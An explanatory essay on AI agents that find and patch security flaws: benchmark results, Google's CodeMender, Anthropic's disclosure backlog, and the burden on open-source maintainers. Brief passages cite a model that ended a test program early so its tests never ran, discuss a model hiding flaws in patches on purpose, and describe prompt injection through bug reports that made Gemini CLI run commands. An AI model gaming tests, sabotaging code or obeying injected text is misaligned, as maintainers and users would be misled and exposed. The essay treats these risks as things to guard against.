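Team Atlanta had another agent choose between several patches, giving it only those that had passed the automatic checks. On the difficult cases, its choices nearly always did better than any single configuration, perhaps because a wrong patch is easier to spot beside a right one. Three candidates were usually enough. Team Atlanta ran each configuration only once, so small differences between them don't mean much.

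It is less clear how much the agent's design matters. In March 2026, Xu and colleagues compared four designs on 19 Java flaws from the competition. One followed a fixed sequence of steps, another was a single agent that chose its own steps, and a third divided the work among several agents. The fourth was Claude Code, a general coding agent not built for security repair. Claude Code repaired 16 of the 19 flaws, and the best specialised system repaired 13. Xu and colleagues conclude that design and the number of revision rounds matter more than the model's ability alone. Team Atlanta, however, found that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent program.

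These findings are compatible, because all four of Team Atlanta's agent programs could already explore the code and revise their work. A fixed sequence of steps can leave the model without information it needs, whereas a general agent can look it up. In an earlier round of the competition, Team Atlanta found that only 5 of 20 patches for the web server Nginx compiled when the model wasn't given two type definitions, while 18 compiled when it was.

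Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence for this in *Vul4Py*, because they tested the same model with and without an agent program. They collected 100 real flaws from 60 Python projects and told every system which lines the human fix had changed. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly fixed four of the flaws when it answered in one go, and 41 when it worked through OpenHands, an agent program that let it run the code and revise its patch.

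Each flaw in Vul4Py comes with two tests. The security test comes from the maintainers' fix and must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The functional test is the project's ordinary test suite, which must pass on both versions. Across all the systems, 119 patches passed the security test, but 15 of those failed the functional test. Reviewers judged 98 of the remaining 104 (94%) equivalent to the maintainers' fix.

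That is much better than the 80% in Team Atlanta's test, probably because the people who wrote the security tests already knew the right repair. A newly found flaw has no such test. The Northwestern study, which covered 112 flaws in 84 projects, shows how much this can matter. The newest Claude model it tested stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests for the fix only about 61% of the time. One sample patch for the programming language PHP raised an error whenever the inputs looked unusual. This stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests, but it blocked calls that PHP should accept.

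### "Half of the AI patches don't work"

The most pessimistic results come from 1Password, which makes a password manager. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, chose six serious flaws, in Linux, Chrome, the mail server Exim, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. All six had become public between late March and mid-May 2026, and each official fix involved changes to several files, functions or paths through the code. (FLAWED stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects".)

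The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 at their default effort settings. They used nine prompts for each flaw, some of which contained false information. There were also three ways of working: a single attempt, revision with the help of a validator, and free exploration. With 20 attempts at each combination, this made 540 patches per flaw and model, or 6,480 in all. They excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the other 6,080:

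| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The last row is the "half" in the title of *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), a podcast episode with one of the researchers. Some of the successful patches were fragile. In Spring AI, an attacker could get commands into a component that evaluates expressions. Both models often altered certain characters in the user's input when they should have replaced the component with a restricted one. Altering the characters blocks the known attack, but another input might still work.

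The share of clean fixes was 31% when the prompt correctly described the flaw and the repair, but 15% when it was wrong about the cause or the repair. Early coverage, such as TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, gave a success rate of 65% with good guidance. 1Password updated its account in October and now gives 31%, so the 65% figure is best avoided.

*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, an OpenSSF guide (Wheeler, 2026), reports several objections. News stories often left out that the study covered only complex flaws. Trail of Bits found that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test the work. It also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit, but acknowledged that blocking an exploit isn't a full repair. Trail of Bits has an interest here because it works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet,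 and the 1Password paper criticises two of that programme's patches.

The grading also had errors that made the models look better than they were. Claude and ChatGPT graded the patches, and their grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026), a hostile blog post, quotes this figure from the paper. It also points out that the Linux maintainers' first fix contained a small counting error, which they corrected in their next change. The models made the same error in 248 of 783 patches, and the graders caught it in only 24. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) also criticizes the paper for arithmetic mistakes and neglect of earlier research, and asks for a correction or retraction.

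The 26% figure has errors in both directions, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how often AI-written patches are right, even for complex flaws. The study is more useful for showing how such patches fail and the danger of wrong guidance. An agent that finds a flaw may misdiagnose it, so someone should check the diagnosis before it goes to the agent that writes the patch.

### Why other scores are above 80%

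The table compares these results with what each test counted as success.

| Test | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern, 112 flaws | Crash stopped | About 90%, newest Claude model tested |
| The same 112 | Maintainers' tests for the fix passed | About 61% |
| Team Atlanta, 63 crashes | Crash stopped and existing tests passed | About 89%, best configuration (calculated) |
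| The same 63 | Reviewers judged the patch correct | About 71% |
| Xu and colleagues, 19 flaws | Crash stopped and existing tests passed | 84%, best system |
| *PatchBench*, 213 tasks | Flaw removed, not just the example input blocked, and functions preserved | 59%, best agent |
| FLAWED, six complex flaws | All known attacks stopped and behaviour preserved | 26%, average over all prompts |

All the scores above 80% count a fix as successful if it stops the crash and, in some cases, also passes the project's existing tests. Under stricter definitions of success, the same agents score 61% or 71%. FLAWED also used harder flaws and averaged its results over good and bad prompts, while the other figures are for the best system in each test.

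*Memorised or copied answers* can also raise scores. A model may have seen the official fix for an old flaw during training, which is why 1Password used recent flaws. In the Northwestern study, an agent with web search fetched the official fix within its first four actions. Another agent found a related fix in the project's history and copied it almost line for line. A human programmer might reasonably copy a fix too, but a new flaw seldom has one available. *PatchBench* counters memorisation by moving flaws into other code and rewriting the code around them. Of its 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any agent.

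PatchBench probably gives the best general estimate for C and C++, because it covers many more flaws than FLAWED, includes simpler ones, and checks more than whether the crash stops. A good agent would perhaps fix a new flaw in such code correctly a little more than half the time. It will do better on a missing check in one function and worse on a flaw that spans several files.

### CodeMender and OSS-Fuzz

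Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that its repair agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, some of them to projects with millions of lines of code. Acceptance by maintainers is better evidence than a benchmark score, because maintainers know what the code is for. But we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many patches Google's staff or the maintainers rejected. Zhang and colleagues' results give some idea of how many of an agent's patches get merged. Their agent stopped the crash for 33 of 45 unpatched flaws from OSS-Fuzz (73%). The researchers checked these patches by hand and submitted several, and maintainers had merged five by the time the researchers wrote the paper.

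Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has passed the details of eligible crashes straight to CodeMender, which investigates several possible causes in parallel. Kilian and Ingram say that CodeMender then tests, in an isolated environment, whether each patch compiles, prevents the original crash and passes the project's functional tests. During the trial, Google engineers also read the patches before maintainers see them. Google sends no patches to projects that ban AI-written code, and any project can opt out.

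Limiting the service to memory errors in C and C++ makes sense because a sanitizer can reliably detect whether a patch has stopped the crash. The engineers' review is still important because a patch can stop the crash without fixing the underlying bug, and the sanitizer can't detect that. Google describes the review as temporary. Before ending it, Google should publish how many patches its engineers reject and why.

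### What each kind of check can guarantee

| Method | What it can guarantee | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and replay | Correct results on the inputs tried | Any other input |
| Human review | Nothing, though a reviewer can judge cause and purpose | Subtle mistakes, especially in long patches |
| Formal proof | A stated property holds for every input | Anything the specification leaves out |
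| Rewriting in a memory-safe language | No memory corruption in code that follows the language's rules | Mistakes in logic, crashes, new bugs from the rewrite |

A good patch must stop the proof of concept from working and pass the tests, but a patch can do both and still be bad, as Lbath and colleagues note in the survey that rated agents' autonomy. Adding inputs makes a test suite more convincing, but no suite can try them all, because Thumbkit's two 32-bit dimensions alone allow about 18 quintillion combinations.

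*Human review* can catch problems that no one thought to test. A reviewer who knows the chat app would see that a 10,000-pixel limit breaks long screenshots. But people make mistakes in security fixes too. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 fixes, mostly from before AI agents, in which about 7% did not fully remove the flaw. In a small pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), people working without AI made 16 repair attempts. Two produced fake fixes, and five ran out of time.

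Mierczuk and colleagues argue that someone who understands a complex flaw well enough to check a patch could usually have written a correct one. That may well be true of the six flaws in their study, but it is much less true of Thumbkit, where the repair is a few lines and the agent also supplies the bad file and a test.

*A formal proof* shows by logic that code has a certain property, whatever the input. One useful property for Thumbkit is that the memory calculation never wraps round. The last version of the patch accepts an image only if its height is at most $L / (4 \times \text{width})$. Multiplying both sides by $4 \times \text{width}$ gives

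$$4 \times \text{width} \times \text{height} \le L$$

$L$ is a billion, well below the value at which a 32-bit number wraps round, so the calculation can't wrap for any image that passes the check. Rounding the division down only makes the check stricter. A complete proof would also have to show that the copying code stays within the memory it has reserved.

The main difficulty is deciding what to prove. A patch that rejected every image would also satisfy the property above, so the specification has to define which images Thumbkit must accept. Maintainers could help write it, as the Guaranteed Safe AI newsletter proposed. Writing a specification is practical for image decoders and encryption libraries, because their correct behaviour is fairly easy to define. It is harder for a chat server, where access rules change often and may be known only to the maintainers.

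*Rewriting in a memory-safe language* such as Rust also protects against flaws that nobody has found. If Thumbkit were in Rust, the multiplication could still wrap round in a normal build, and the program would still reserve too little memory. But Rust would stop the program at the first attempt to write outside that memory, so the attacker could crash the program but not take it over.

Rust doesn't prevent mistakes in logic, such as Rocket.Chat's failure to wait for its password check. Java is also memory-safe, yet Log4j, a logging library written in Java, had one of the most damaging flaws of recent years. Programmers can switch off some of Rust's protections where they need direct control of memory, and rewriting code in Rust can introduce new bugs.

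A project can sometimes get part of the benefit without a rewrite. Google DeepMind had CodeMender add notes about buffer sizes to parts of the image library libwebp, so that the compiler would insert checks on memory access. Google DeepMind said these checks would have made a 2023 libwebp flaw that attackers used against iPhones unexploitable. Lbath and colleagues found that established secure design practices are the best-supported ways to reduce vulnerabilities, while practices that rely on language models are the least measured. A library that has already had several memory errors may benefit more from this kind of hardening than from another round of individual patches.

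### Accepting patches from a model that may err or insert a flaw

A project should treat an AI-written patch like one from a capable contributor it doesn't know. Suppose 100 patches pass the automatic checks and 20 of them are wrong, as with Team Atlanta's best configuration. A reviewer who accepts all 80 correct patches would have to catch 14 of the 20 wrong ones to bring the share of wrong patches among those accepted down to 7%, the rate of incomplete fixes in the older study. The comparison is rough, since Team Atlanta also counted patches that broke normal behaviour, but it shows that a quick review isn't enough.

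The Northwestern researchers call a patch that hides a flaw "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it makes people think the problem is solved. That is too strong for a patch that at least makes attacks harder. But a maintainer who merges a partial fix will probably close the report, and then nobody will look for the rest of the flaw.

The agent shouldn't be able to change the tests that decide whether its patch is accepted, or to see all of them. *Helpful or Harmful?* cites a case in which a model, told to make every test pass, learned to end the test program early so that the tests never ran. Before reading the patch, maintainers should also write down what the program must still accept, because an agent's explanation can make a bad restriction sound reasonable. They should then rescan the changed code for new flaws. Peng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*,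 warn that a patch can pass all its functional tests and still be insecure.

Deliberate sabotage is harder to guard against, because a model inserting a flaw on purpose would choose one that the tests and reviewers were likely to miss. The benchmarks above don't help much, because they measure how often models fail at repairs, and a patch with a well-hidden flaw would count as a success. Having a different developer's model review the patch makes sabotage harder, though both models might overlook the same thing. Short patches also help, because it is difficult to hide much in four lines. If an agent also tidies up the surrounding code, the maintainer should ask for that as a separate change.

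An outsider could also make a well-behaved repair agent harm the project by putting instructions in the bug reports or code comments it reads. One of the six flaws in the 1Password study, with a CVSS score of 10, let malicious text make Gemini CLI run commands on the user's machine. A repair agent should therefore work without passwords or signing keys, and it should be able to propose changes but not merge or release them. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents whose authority is limited or whose behaviour people can audit. Projects can't assume an agent comes with these limits, so they have to impose them.

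For login systems, encryption, software updates and the sandboxes that contain AI agents, a maintainer could use the agent's report and failing input but write the fix without looking at its patch. This saves less time than using the agent's patch, but it keeps the model's code out of the systems where a hidden flaw would do the most damage. The maintainer can still compare the two patches afterwards and investigate any differences.

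## How much maintainers can review and merge

A patch that an agent has written and tested still needs a maintainer to accept it, and maintainers have far more reports to handle than they did a year ago. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* cites a count of 88,601 CVEs published in 2026 by 29 October, more than twice as many as by the same date in 2025. A large share of them concern open-source projects, where mostly unpaid volunteers check the reports, write the fixes and ship the releases. (A GHSA is a GitHub Security Advisory, a notice about a flaw that a project publishes through GitHub.)

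### What one report involves

If a scanning programme reports the Thumbkit overflow through GitHub, the report appears in a private tab that only the project's administrators can see, and Thumbkit's maintainer has to read it. A maintainer of the image library ImageMagick says it takes 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, complains that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive.

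Next she tries to reproduce the crash by building the current release and opening the bad image. She also tests older releases, because the advisory must list the affected versions, and checks whether anyone has already reported the flaw. AI has made reproduction easier. Stenberg says that producing a working demonstration used to be very complicated for reporters and now takes "a prompt or two".

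To judge a flaw's severity, a maintainer has to know how people use the software. curl recently fixed a flaw in which a malicious server could make it use memory it had already released, and then run the attacker's commands. curl's maintainers rated the flaw high rather than critical because it can be exploited only under specific conditions, and most attempts would just crash curl. The victim has to be uploading a file of roughly 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server, and the attacker has to predict how curl has arranged its memory, which differs between Linux distributions.

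She then writes a fix or reviews the one that came with the report. Some patches that Anthropic's OSS Scanner suggested to curl were almost exactly right, but *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that people more often had to work out the fix themselves. She also looks for the same mistake elsewhere in Thumbkit. Stenberg has noticed that as soon as curl announces a fix, "an army of AI-using researchers" searches for anything the fix missed.

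Thumbkit's maintainer tests the change on every system the project supports, then makes a release and publishes the advisory. At curl, an advisory lists the affected versions, the type of mistake, the part of the program it was in and a link to the original report. Curl's maintainers also work out when the mistake first entered the code.

A rough formula shows which of these steps limits the number of fixes:

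$$\text{fixes per week} = \frac{q \times h}{r + q \times f}$$

Here $h$ is the hours a maintainer has each week, $r$ is the hours it takes to assess a report, $q$ is the share of reports that need a fix, and $f$ is the hours it takes to write, test and release a fix. Suppose Thumbkit's maintainer has six hours a week, each report takes one hour to assess, half of the reports need a fix, and each fix takes four hours. She completes 0.5 × 6 / (1 + 0.5 × 4) = 1 fix a week.

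If someone else removes every report that doesn't need a fix, $q$ rises to 1, but she still manages only 6 / (1 + 4) = 1.2 fixes a week. If the remaining reports also come with good patches that cut her work on each fix to 1.5 hours, she manages 6 / (1 + 1.5) = 2.4. These numbers are invented, but a tested patch will generally save more time than filtering the reports, unless most of them are worthless.

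### Too many good reports

curl ended its paid bug bounty in January 2026 because it was receiving too many poor AI-generated reports. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says reports of invented flaws had almost stopped by spring. He now faces "high volume, high quality" reports, which he considers a much harder problem.

Other projects have had the same experience. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). If each took as long to read as an ImageMagick report, just reading them would take 35 to 70 hours a month. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

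Maintainers also review ordinary contributions, and AI increases that work too. In *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, Zorz (2026) reports that authors at the ACM, a society for computing professionals, have warned of this.

curl has tried several ways of coping. It accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July 2026, a month that *curl summer of bliss*, on daniel.haxx.se, announced in advance. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg concedes that this doesn't reduce the work per flaw and gives attackers a little more time, but hopes that more people will share the load. The maintainers also considered dismissing all low-severity flaws. They decided against it because the CVE system has an appeals process, so somebody else would assign the identifier and the flaw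 would come back to them anyway.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic's counts are the most detailed public record of how many findings get through this process. It published the first set in May and updated its dashboard on 2 November. The percentages in the table are shares of all candidates as of the November update.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
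| Reviewed, nearly all by outside firms | At least 1,752 (7.6%) | 6,376 (16.8%) |
| Confirmed as real | At least 1,587 (6.9%) | 6,009 (15.8%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 (6.9%) | 5,087 (13.4%) |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | Not given | 3,635 (9.6%) |
| Patched | 97 (0.4%) | 629 (1.7%) |

(The May figures for review and confirmation cover only candidates that Claude rated high or critical.)

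The November column lists 6,009 confirmed flaws and 5,087 reports to maintainers, but only 1,862 of those reports were of flaws that outside firms had confirmed. Anthropic sent the other 3,225, or 63%, directly to maintainers without that check, in some cases because they had asked for unreviewed findings. In May, the share sent without the check was 71%.

So 4,147 confirmed findings had not gone to maintainers by that route. Some were flaws that maintainers already knew about. Others are waiting because Anthropic and its partners, like maintainers, are short of people and can't yet report them.

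The patched share of flaws reported to maintainers rose from 6.1% in May to 12.4% in November, but the number without a known patch also grew, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched 532 flaws over those 23 weeks, or about 23 a week. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The backlog is probably smaller than it looks, since maintainers will decide that many of the reports describe harmless bugs, as curl's maintainers did with 36 of their 45.

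### Why the ledger shows only 217 fixes

Anthropic also publishes a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. At first, an entry contains little more than a hash, a digital fingerprint calculated from the finding's details. Outsiders can't work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, they can use it to check that nobody has changed them. On 2 November, the ledger had 7,349 entries, with 217 listed as fixed, while the dashboard showed 629 patches.

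The most likely explanation is the delay before publication. The dashboard includes every patch Anthropic knows of, but the ledger shows a flaw's project, type and identifier only when its disclosure window closes, normally about 45 days after a patch. If Thumbkit's maintainer merged her fix on 10 October, Anthropic could have counted it in the total for 2 November without yet saying anything about Thumbkit.

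The delay may not explain the whole gap. If it were always 45 days, the ledger for 2 November would cover patches up to about 18 September, and maintainers would have had to produce the other 412 in the following six and a half weeks. That seems unlikely, because the ledger's count rose by only 15 between 8 September and 2 November, which would imply 15 patches from late July to mid-September. Some windows may be longer, or Anthropic may be slow to update the entries. VulnCheck noticed a similar gap in June, when the ledger still listed the same 27 fixes as at its launch, although Anthropic had announced 88 advisories. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing the number of patched flaws whose windows are still open.

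### VulnCheck's criticism and Anthropic's reasons

VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". It also points out that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November, while the ledger gained 15 fixes. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that somebody else will find the flaw first.

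VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 "reported findings" is unfair to Anthropic in two ways. The 37,966 are candidates, and most have never reached a maintainer. VulnCheck also uses the ledger's count of fixes, which is lower than the dashboard's 629 patches. VulnCheck's figures give a rate of 0.6%, whereas dividing the dashboard's patches by the 5,087 reports gives 12.4%. That is still low for a programme meant to protect people, and VulnCheck's point about waiting applies to the thousands of candidates that nobody has reviewed.

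Anthropic hasn't answered VulnCheck's November post directly, but it had given three reasons for the small number of patches in May. The first was that most disclosure windows were still open, so many more patches would arrive soon. This was reasonable at the time and still applies to recent reports, but it doesn't explain why so many older ones have no known patch. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May, and the 90-day windows for those reports had all closed by late August. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for these reports, 967 (61%) would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Anthropic has since withdrawn some reports or removed them as duplicates, so the true share could be lower.

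Another reason was that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. Anthropic then has to use Claude to search for the patch, and may miss it. VulnCheck searched CVE records, advisories and changes to the Linux kernel, and found 442 CVEs that it attributes to Anthropic, while Anthropic's dashboard lists 230. The two totals may not cover the same work, but they suggest that Anthropic's records are incomplete. Counting silent fixes could plausibly raise the patched share by a few percentage points, but the share would exceed half only if Anthropic had missed about 1,900 patches.

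The remaining reason, and I think the most important, is maintainers' limited capacity. Several told Anthropic they had far too little time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they could design patches. Anthropic said high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. This average can only include flaws that have already been patched, so it leaves out the slow cases and makes maintainers look faster than they are.

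VulnCheck is right that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. The low share of fixes doesn't show that the findings are bad, but it does suggest that Anthropic gains little by sending more reports to a project that hasn't dealt with the previous ones.

### Companies that patch their own code

Anthropic's business customers used its scanning tool to patch 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week, while open-source maintainers later averaged 23 a week for the flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

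A company can skip much of the work that Thumbkit's maintainer does. If the photo site's engineers find a flaw in their own upload page, they don't have to interpret a stranger's report or write an advisory for users they have never met. They already know how the site uses the code, they can put the fix on their servers the same day, and the company pays them for the work.

The two rates aren't a fair measure of skill or effort. Anthropic doesn't say how many companies took part, how many flaws the tool found or how serious they were, so nobody can calculate the share that the companies fixed. The companies may also have fixed the easiest flaws first. The comparison still suggests that paid time and familiarity with the code matter a great deal, and an outside programme can supply some of both.

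### Who does the checking

Several programmes now try to take work off maintainers, and they differ mainly in who checks the findings.

In *Patch the Planet*, Trail of Bits engineers reproduce each finding, compare it with the project's threat model, remove duplicates and correct the severity before a maintainer sees anything. OpenAI says the engineers also write patches in the form each project prefers, while maintainers decide what to merge and how to handle disclosure. One maintainer told Trail of Bits that the patches needed only minor tweaks, and that other AI-generated reports usually identify a real bug but are "almost always wrong about the security model of our project".

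Of the 2,055 issues the engineers had reported by November, 679 had a patch. Maintainers had merged 472 of those patches (70%), and the other 207 were still open. The remaining 1,376 issues had no patch. The engineers' time for writing patches seems to limit this programme more than the maintainers' willingness to merge them does. The engineers probably wrote the easiest or most urgent patches first, so maintainers may merge a smaller share of later ones.

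Some maintainers prefer to write their own fixes. The team behind aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, received a group of private reports in the programme's first week. Trail of Bits says the team wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours.

A critical flaw can need much more coordination. The security firms Calif and Wiz independently found the same critical flaw in PHP, which runs many websites. PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. Over about two months, OpenAI and companies such as Cloudflare helped with research and technical support, and prepared protections for websites before the details became public.

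In *Codename MDASH*, a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, a Microsoft model scans the code, GitHub's security researchers remove duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers reproduce the remaining findings and suggest fixes. They spend about two days on each project. Wolf and Cochran (2026) write in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that this process reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects, including ImageMagick and the networking library Netty.

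By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws. Only 14 of the fixes were in an official release, 商傳媒 reports, so most users couldn't yet install the other 41. All six projects had received support from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, so they were probably better prepared than most.

At the *Apache Software Foundation*, project committees do much of the human work before the scan by writing threat models. Trail of Bits advises any maintainer who receives too many AI-generated reports to write similar guidance. Without it, models tend to rate every flaw as critical, and pyca/cryptography's security documentation greatly reduced the number of false reports. Writing this guidance might take a maintainer a day, but every later scan can use it. Simple AI tools can remove most duplicate reports.

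*OSS Scanner* leaves maintainers to check its reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October and had reviewed only about 6,000. Projects that sign up get their reports sooner because nobody reviews them first. VulnCheck objects that this shifts validation to maintainers. It does, but only for projects that sign up, and Anthropic says the service is for those that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

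curl's experience supports both sides. Its first delivery contained 23 ordinary bugs as well as the 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg filed the 45 one at a time over several days to soften the effect on the team, and the maintainers "worked fiercely" to assess them. Within two weeks, they had dealt with about 30 of the 41 real problems. Stenberg found most of them so trivial that curl may leave the service. But an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner also found the memory flaw that curl rated high, which Stenberg calls one of curl's worst in a long time. A project that refuses unreviewed reports could miss something like that, or hear about it much later.

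| Programme | Who checks before the maintainers do | Flaws or issues reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet, 72 codebases | Trail of Bits engineers | 2,055 | 472 | 23% |
| MDASH, six projects | GitHub and Microsoft researchers | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Anthropic's disclosures, 680 projects | Outside firms for 37% of reports, nobody for the rest | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| OSS Scanner, curl only | Nobody | 45 | About 30 | 67% |

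The shares in the last column aren't a fair way to rank the programmes, because the projects and bugs differed. The service with no human checking has the highest share because it sent its reports to curl, whose experienced team had asked for them and worked hard on them. Curl's fixes were also mostly for harmless bugs. MDASH covered six prepared projects, while Anthropic sent reports to 680, many of which had presumably never asked for any. A fair test, which nobody seems to have run, would randomly assign similar projects to receive raw reports, checked reports, or checked reports with patches, then count the serious flaws fixed per hour of maintainers' time.

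Until someone does, it makes sense to match the service to the project. A large team with its own security specialists can take raw reports and may prefer them. The only maintainer of a library like Thumbkit, who works on it part-time, needs a few checked reports with patches, sent no faster than she can handle them.

### What Akrites and Gold Eagle are for

Separate programmes can report the same flaw to the same maintainer, as Torvalds's complaint shows. Even if each scanning company removed all its own duplicates, it would not know what the others had sent, so somebody has to compare reports across companies.

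Gold Eagle, which the US government launched in July 2026, is meant to do this on a national scale. The White House described it as a coordinated system for receiving and patching vulnerabilities, and Poireault reports that it should lead to a "vulnerability clearinghouse" for open-source software and critical infrastructure companies. The cybersecurity agency CISA, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies are expected to take part. A clearinghouse that received reports from every large scanner could combine six reports about Thumbkit into one and warn a power company that uses the library. It would also hold a list of unpatched flaws that attackers would want to steal.

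At the end of June, the Linux Foundation announced Akrites, an industry effort to help open-source maintainers get flaws fixed faster. Anthropic says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it supports both Akrites and Gold Eagle, which it describes as "coordinated vulnerability-fixing" efforts.

Poireault counts Akrites among at least five such industry projects that started within about two months. Some serve particular customers. Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, focuses on the open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use. Chainguard, the security company behind another, says banks have asked it for help because they can find flaws with AI models but aren't equipped to fix them.

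Coordination can remove duplicate work and put a bank's engineers in touch with a maintainer who needs them, but it can't replace the hours that the maintainer spends on the fix. With so many coordinators, each may also want its own meetings and status reports. The programmes could guard against this by letting a maintainer name a single contact through whom they all send their findings.

### Projects that nobody maintains

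Of the 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent by November, 1,452 (29%) had received no reply. Finders therefore often have to judge why a maintainer hasn't replied, and no reply doesn't necessarily mean that the project is abandoned. Some of the reports were recent, and some maintainers may have fixed the flaw without answering.

A project with no recent changes may still have a responsive maintainer. Thumbkit's, for example, still answers her email. A programme could check this with little effort by asking each project for a security contact before people spend time reviewing its candidates. If nobody answers, the finder can try earlier contributors, the package registry and any large company that uses the software.

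If there really is no maintainer, no one can merge a patch into the upstream repository. Someone can fix the flaw in a *fork*, a separate copy of the project with its own maintainers, but this protects only the users who switch to it. Programs that download Thumbkit automatically will keep fetching the old version. A company that uses the library can also patch its own copy or switch to another library. Switching may be the best option if Thumbkit is likely to contain more flaws.

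A new maintainer could take over the original project instead, so that the fix reaches users through an ordinary update. But the volunteer may be an attacker. In 2018, the maintainer of event-stream, a popular JavaScript library, handed it to a stranger who had offered to help, and the new version included code designed to steal bitcoin. An established foundation or a company with a known engineer would be safer. Whoever takes over should also expect to stay, because an agent that found one flaw in neglected code will probably find others.

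Scanning an abandoned project can still be worthwhile if many people depend on it. Writing many patches makes little sense when nobody can merge them, but the scan may lead to a warning to stop using the software. Reviewers should then spend their time confirming the worst flaw and helping the largest users switch to something else.

### Maintainers who refuse AI-written code

Some projects have active maintainers but ban AI-written code. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned it in 2024, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. A programme that submits AI-written patches to such a project will waste the maintainers' time and may damage their trust in its other reports. Google's CodeMender sends no patches to these projects, which is the right default.

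If a project bans AI-written code, the finder can still send a short description of the flaw and the input that triggers it, and a person can write the fix, as aiohttp's maintainers did by choice. The finder should leave the agent's patch out of the report unless the maintainers ask for it, because someone who has read the patch may find it hard to write an independent one. Without the agent's patches, Thumbkit's maintainer in the earlier example would complete 1.2 fixes a week instead of 2.4. A programme could make up some of the difference by paying a programmer to write fixes without AI.

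Refusing AI-generated *reports* is harder to defend. People who object to AI often tell Stenberg to ignore such reports, but he replies that they describe real problems and that pretending otherwise would betray curl's users. Some of curl's developers also sell support for it, under contracts that oblige them to provide secure releases. Most volunteers have no such obligation, and a maintainer with two hours a week may reasonably decline to read a report several hundred lines long. But an attacker can find the same flaw with the same tools, so a programme that believes a flaw is serious should have a person confirm it and explain it to the maintainer in a few sentences.

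## How attackers use published fixes and how long flaws stay secret

When Thumbkit's maintainer merges her fix for the overflow, she also shows attackers where the overflow was. The project's public history displays the old and new code side by side. The new lines check an image's dimensions before the multiplication, so anyone who reads them can infer that older versions don't. If she included the agent's test, the repository also contains an image that crashes every unpatched copy.

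Security researchers call this kind of comparison patch diffing. It used to need a specialist, and there were far more code changes than specialists could read. An agent can read every change to every popular project and pick out the ones that look like security fixes. A vague description such as "tidy size calculation" might hide a fix from a tired person, but probably not from an agent that reads the code itself.

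Maintainers can reduce the risk by preparing the fix in private, merging and releasing it on the same day, and holding back the test until most users have updated. Busy projects don't always manage this. For example, if the maintainers in the MDASH pilot merged their 41 unreleased fixes in public, attackers could already study them.

### Who is exposed, and when

The timeline below follows the Thumbkit flaw. The timings are invented, except for the 30 days the finder waits after the release before publishing full details. Anthropic plans to wait that long from January 2027.

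| Day | Event | Who can know about the flaw | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An agent finds the flaw | The finder, and anyone who finds it independently | All users |
| 3 | The finder reports it privately | The maintainer too | All users |
| 20 | The maintainer merges the fix | Anyone who reads the repository | All users |
| 24 | The project releases a new version with a security notice | Everyone | Users who haven't updated |
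| 25 | The photo site updates | Everyone | Phones with the chat app, printers |
| 40 | Most phones have updated | Everyone | The remaining phones, printers |
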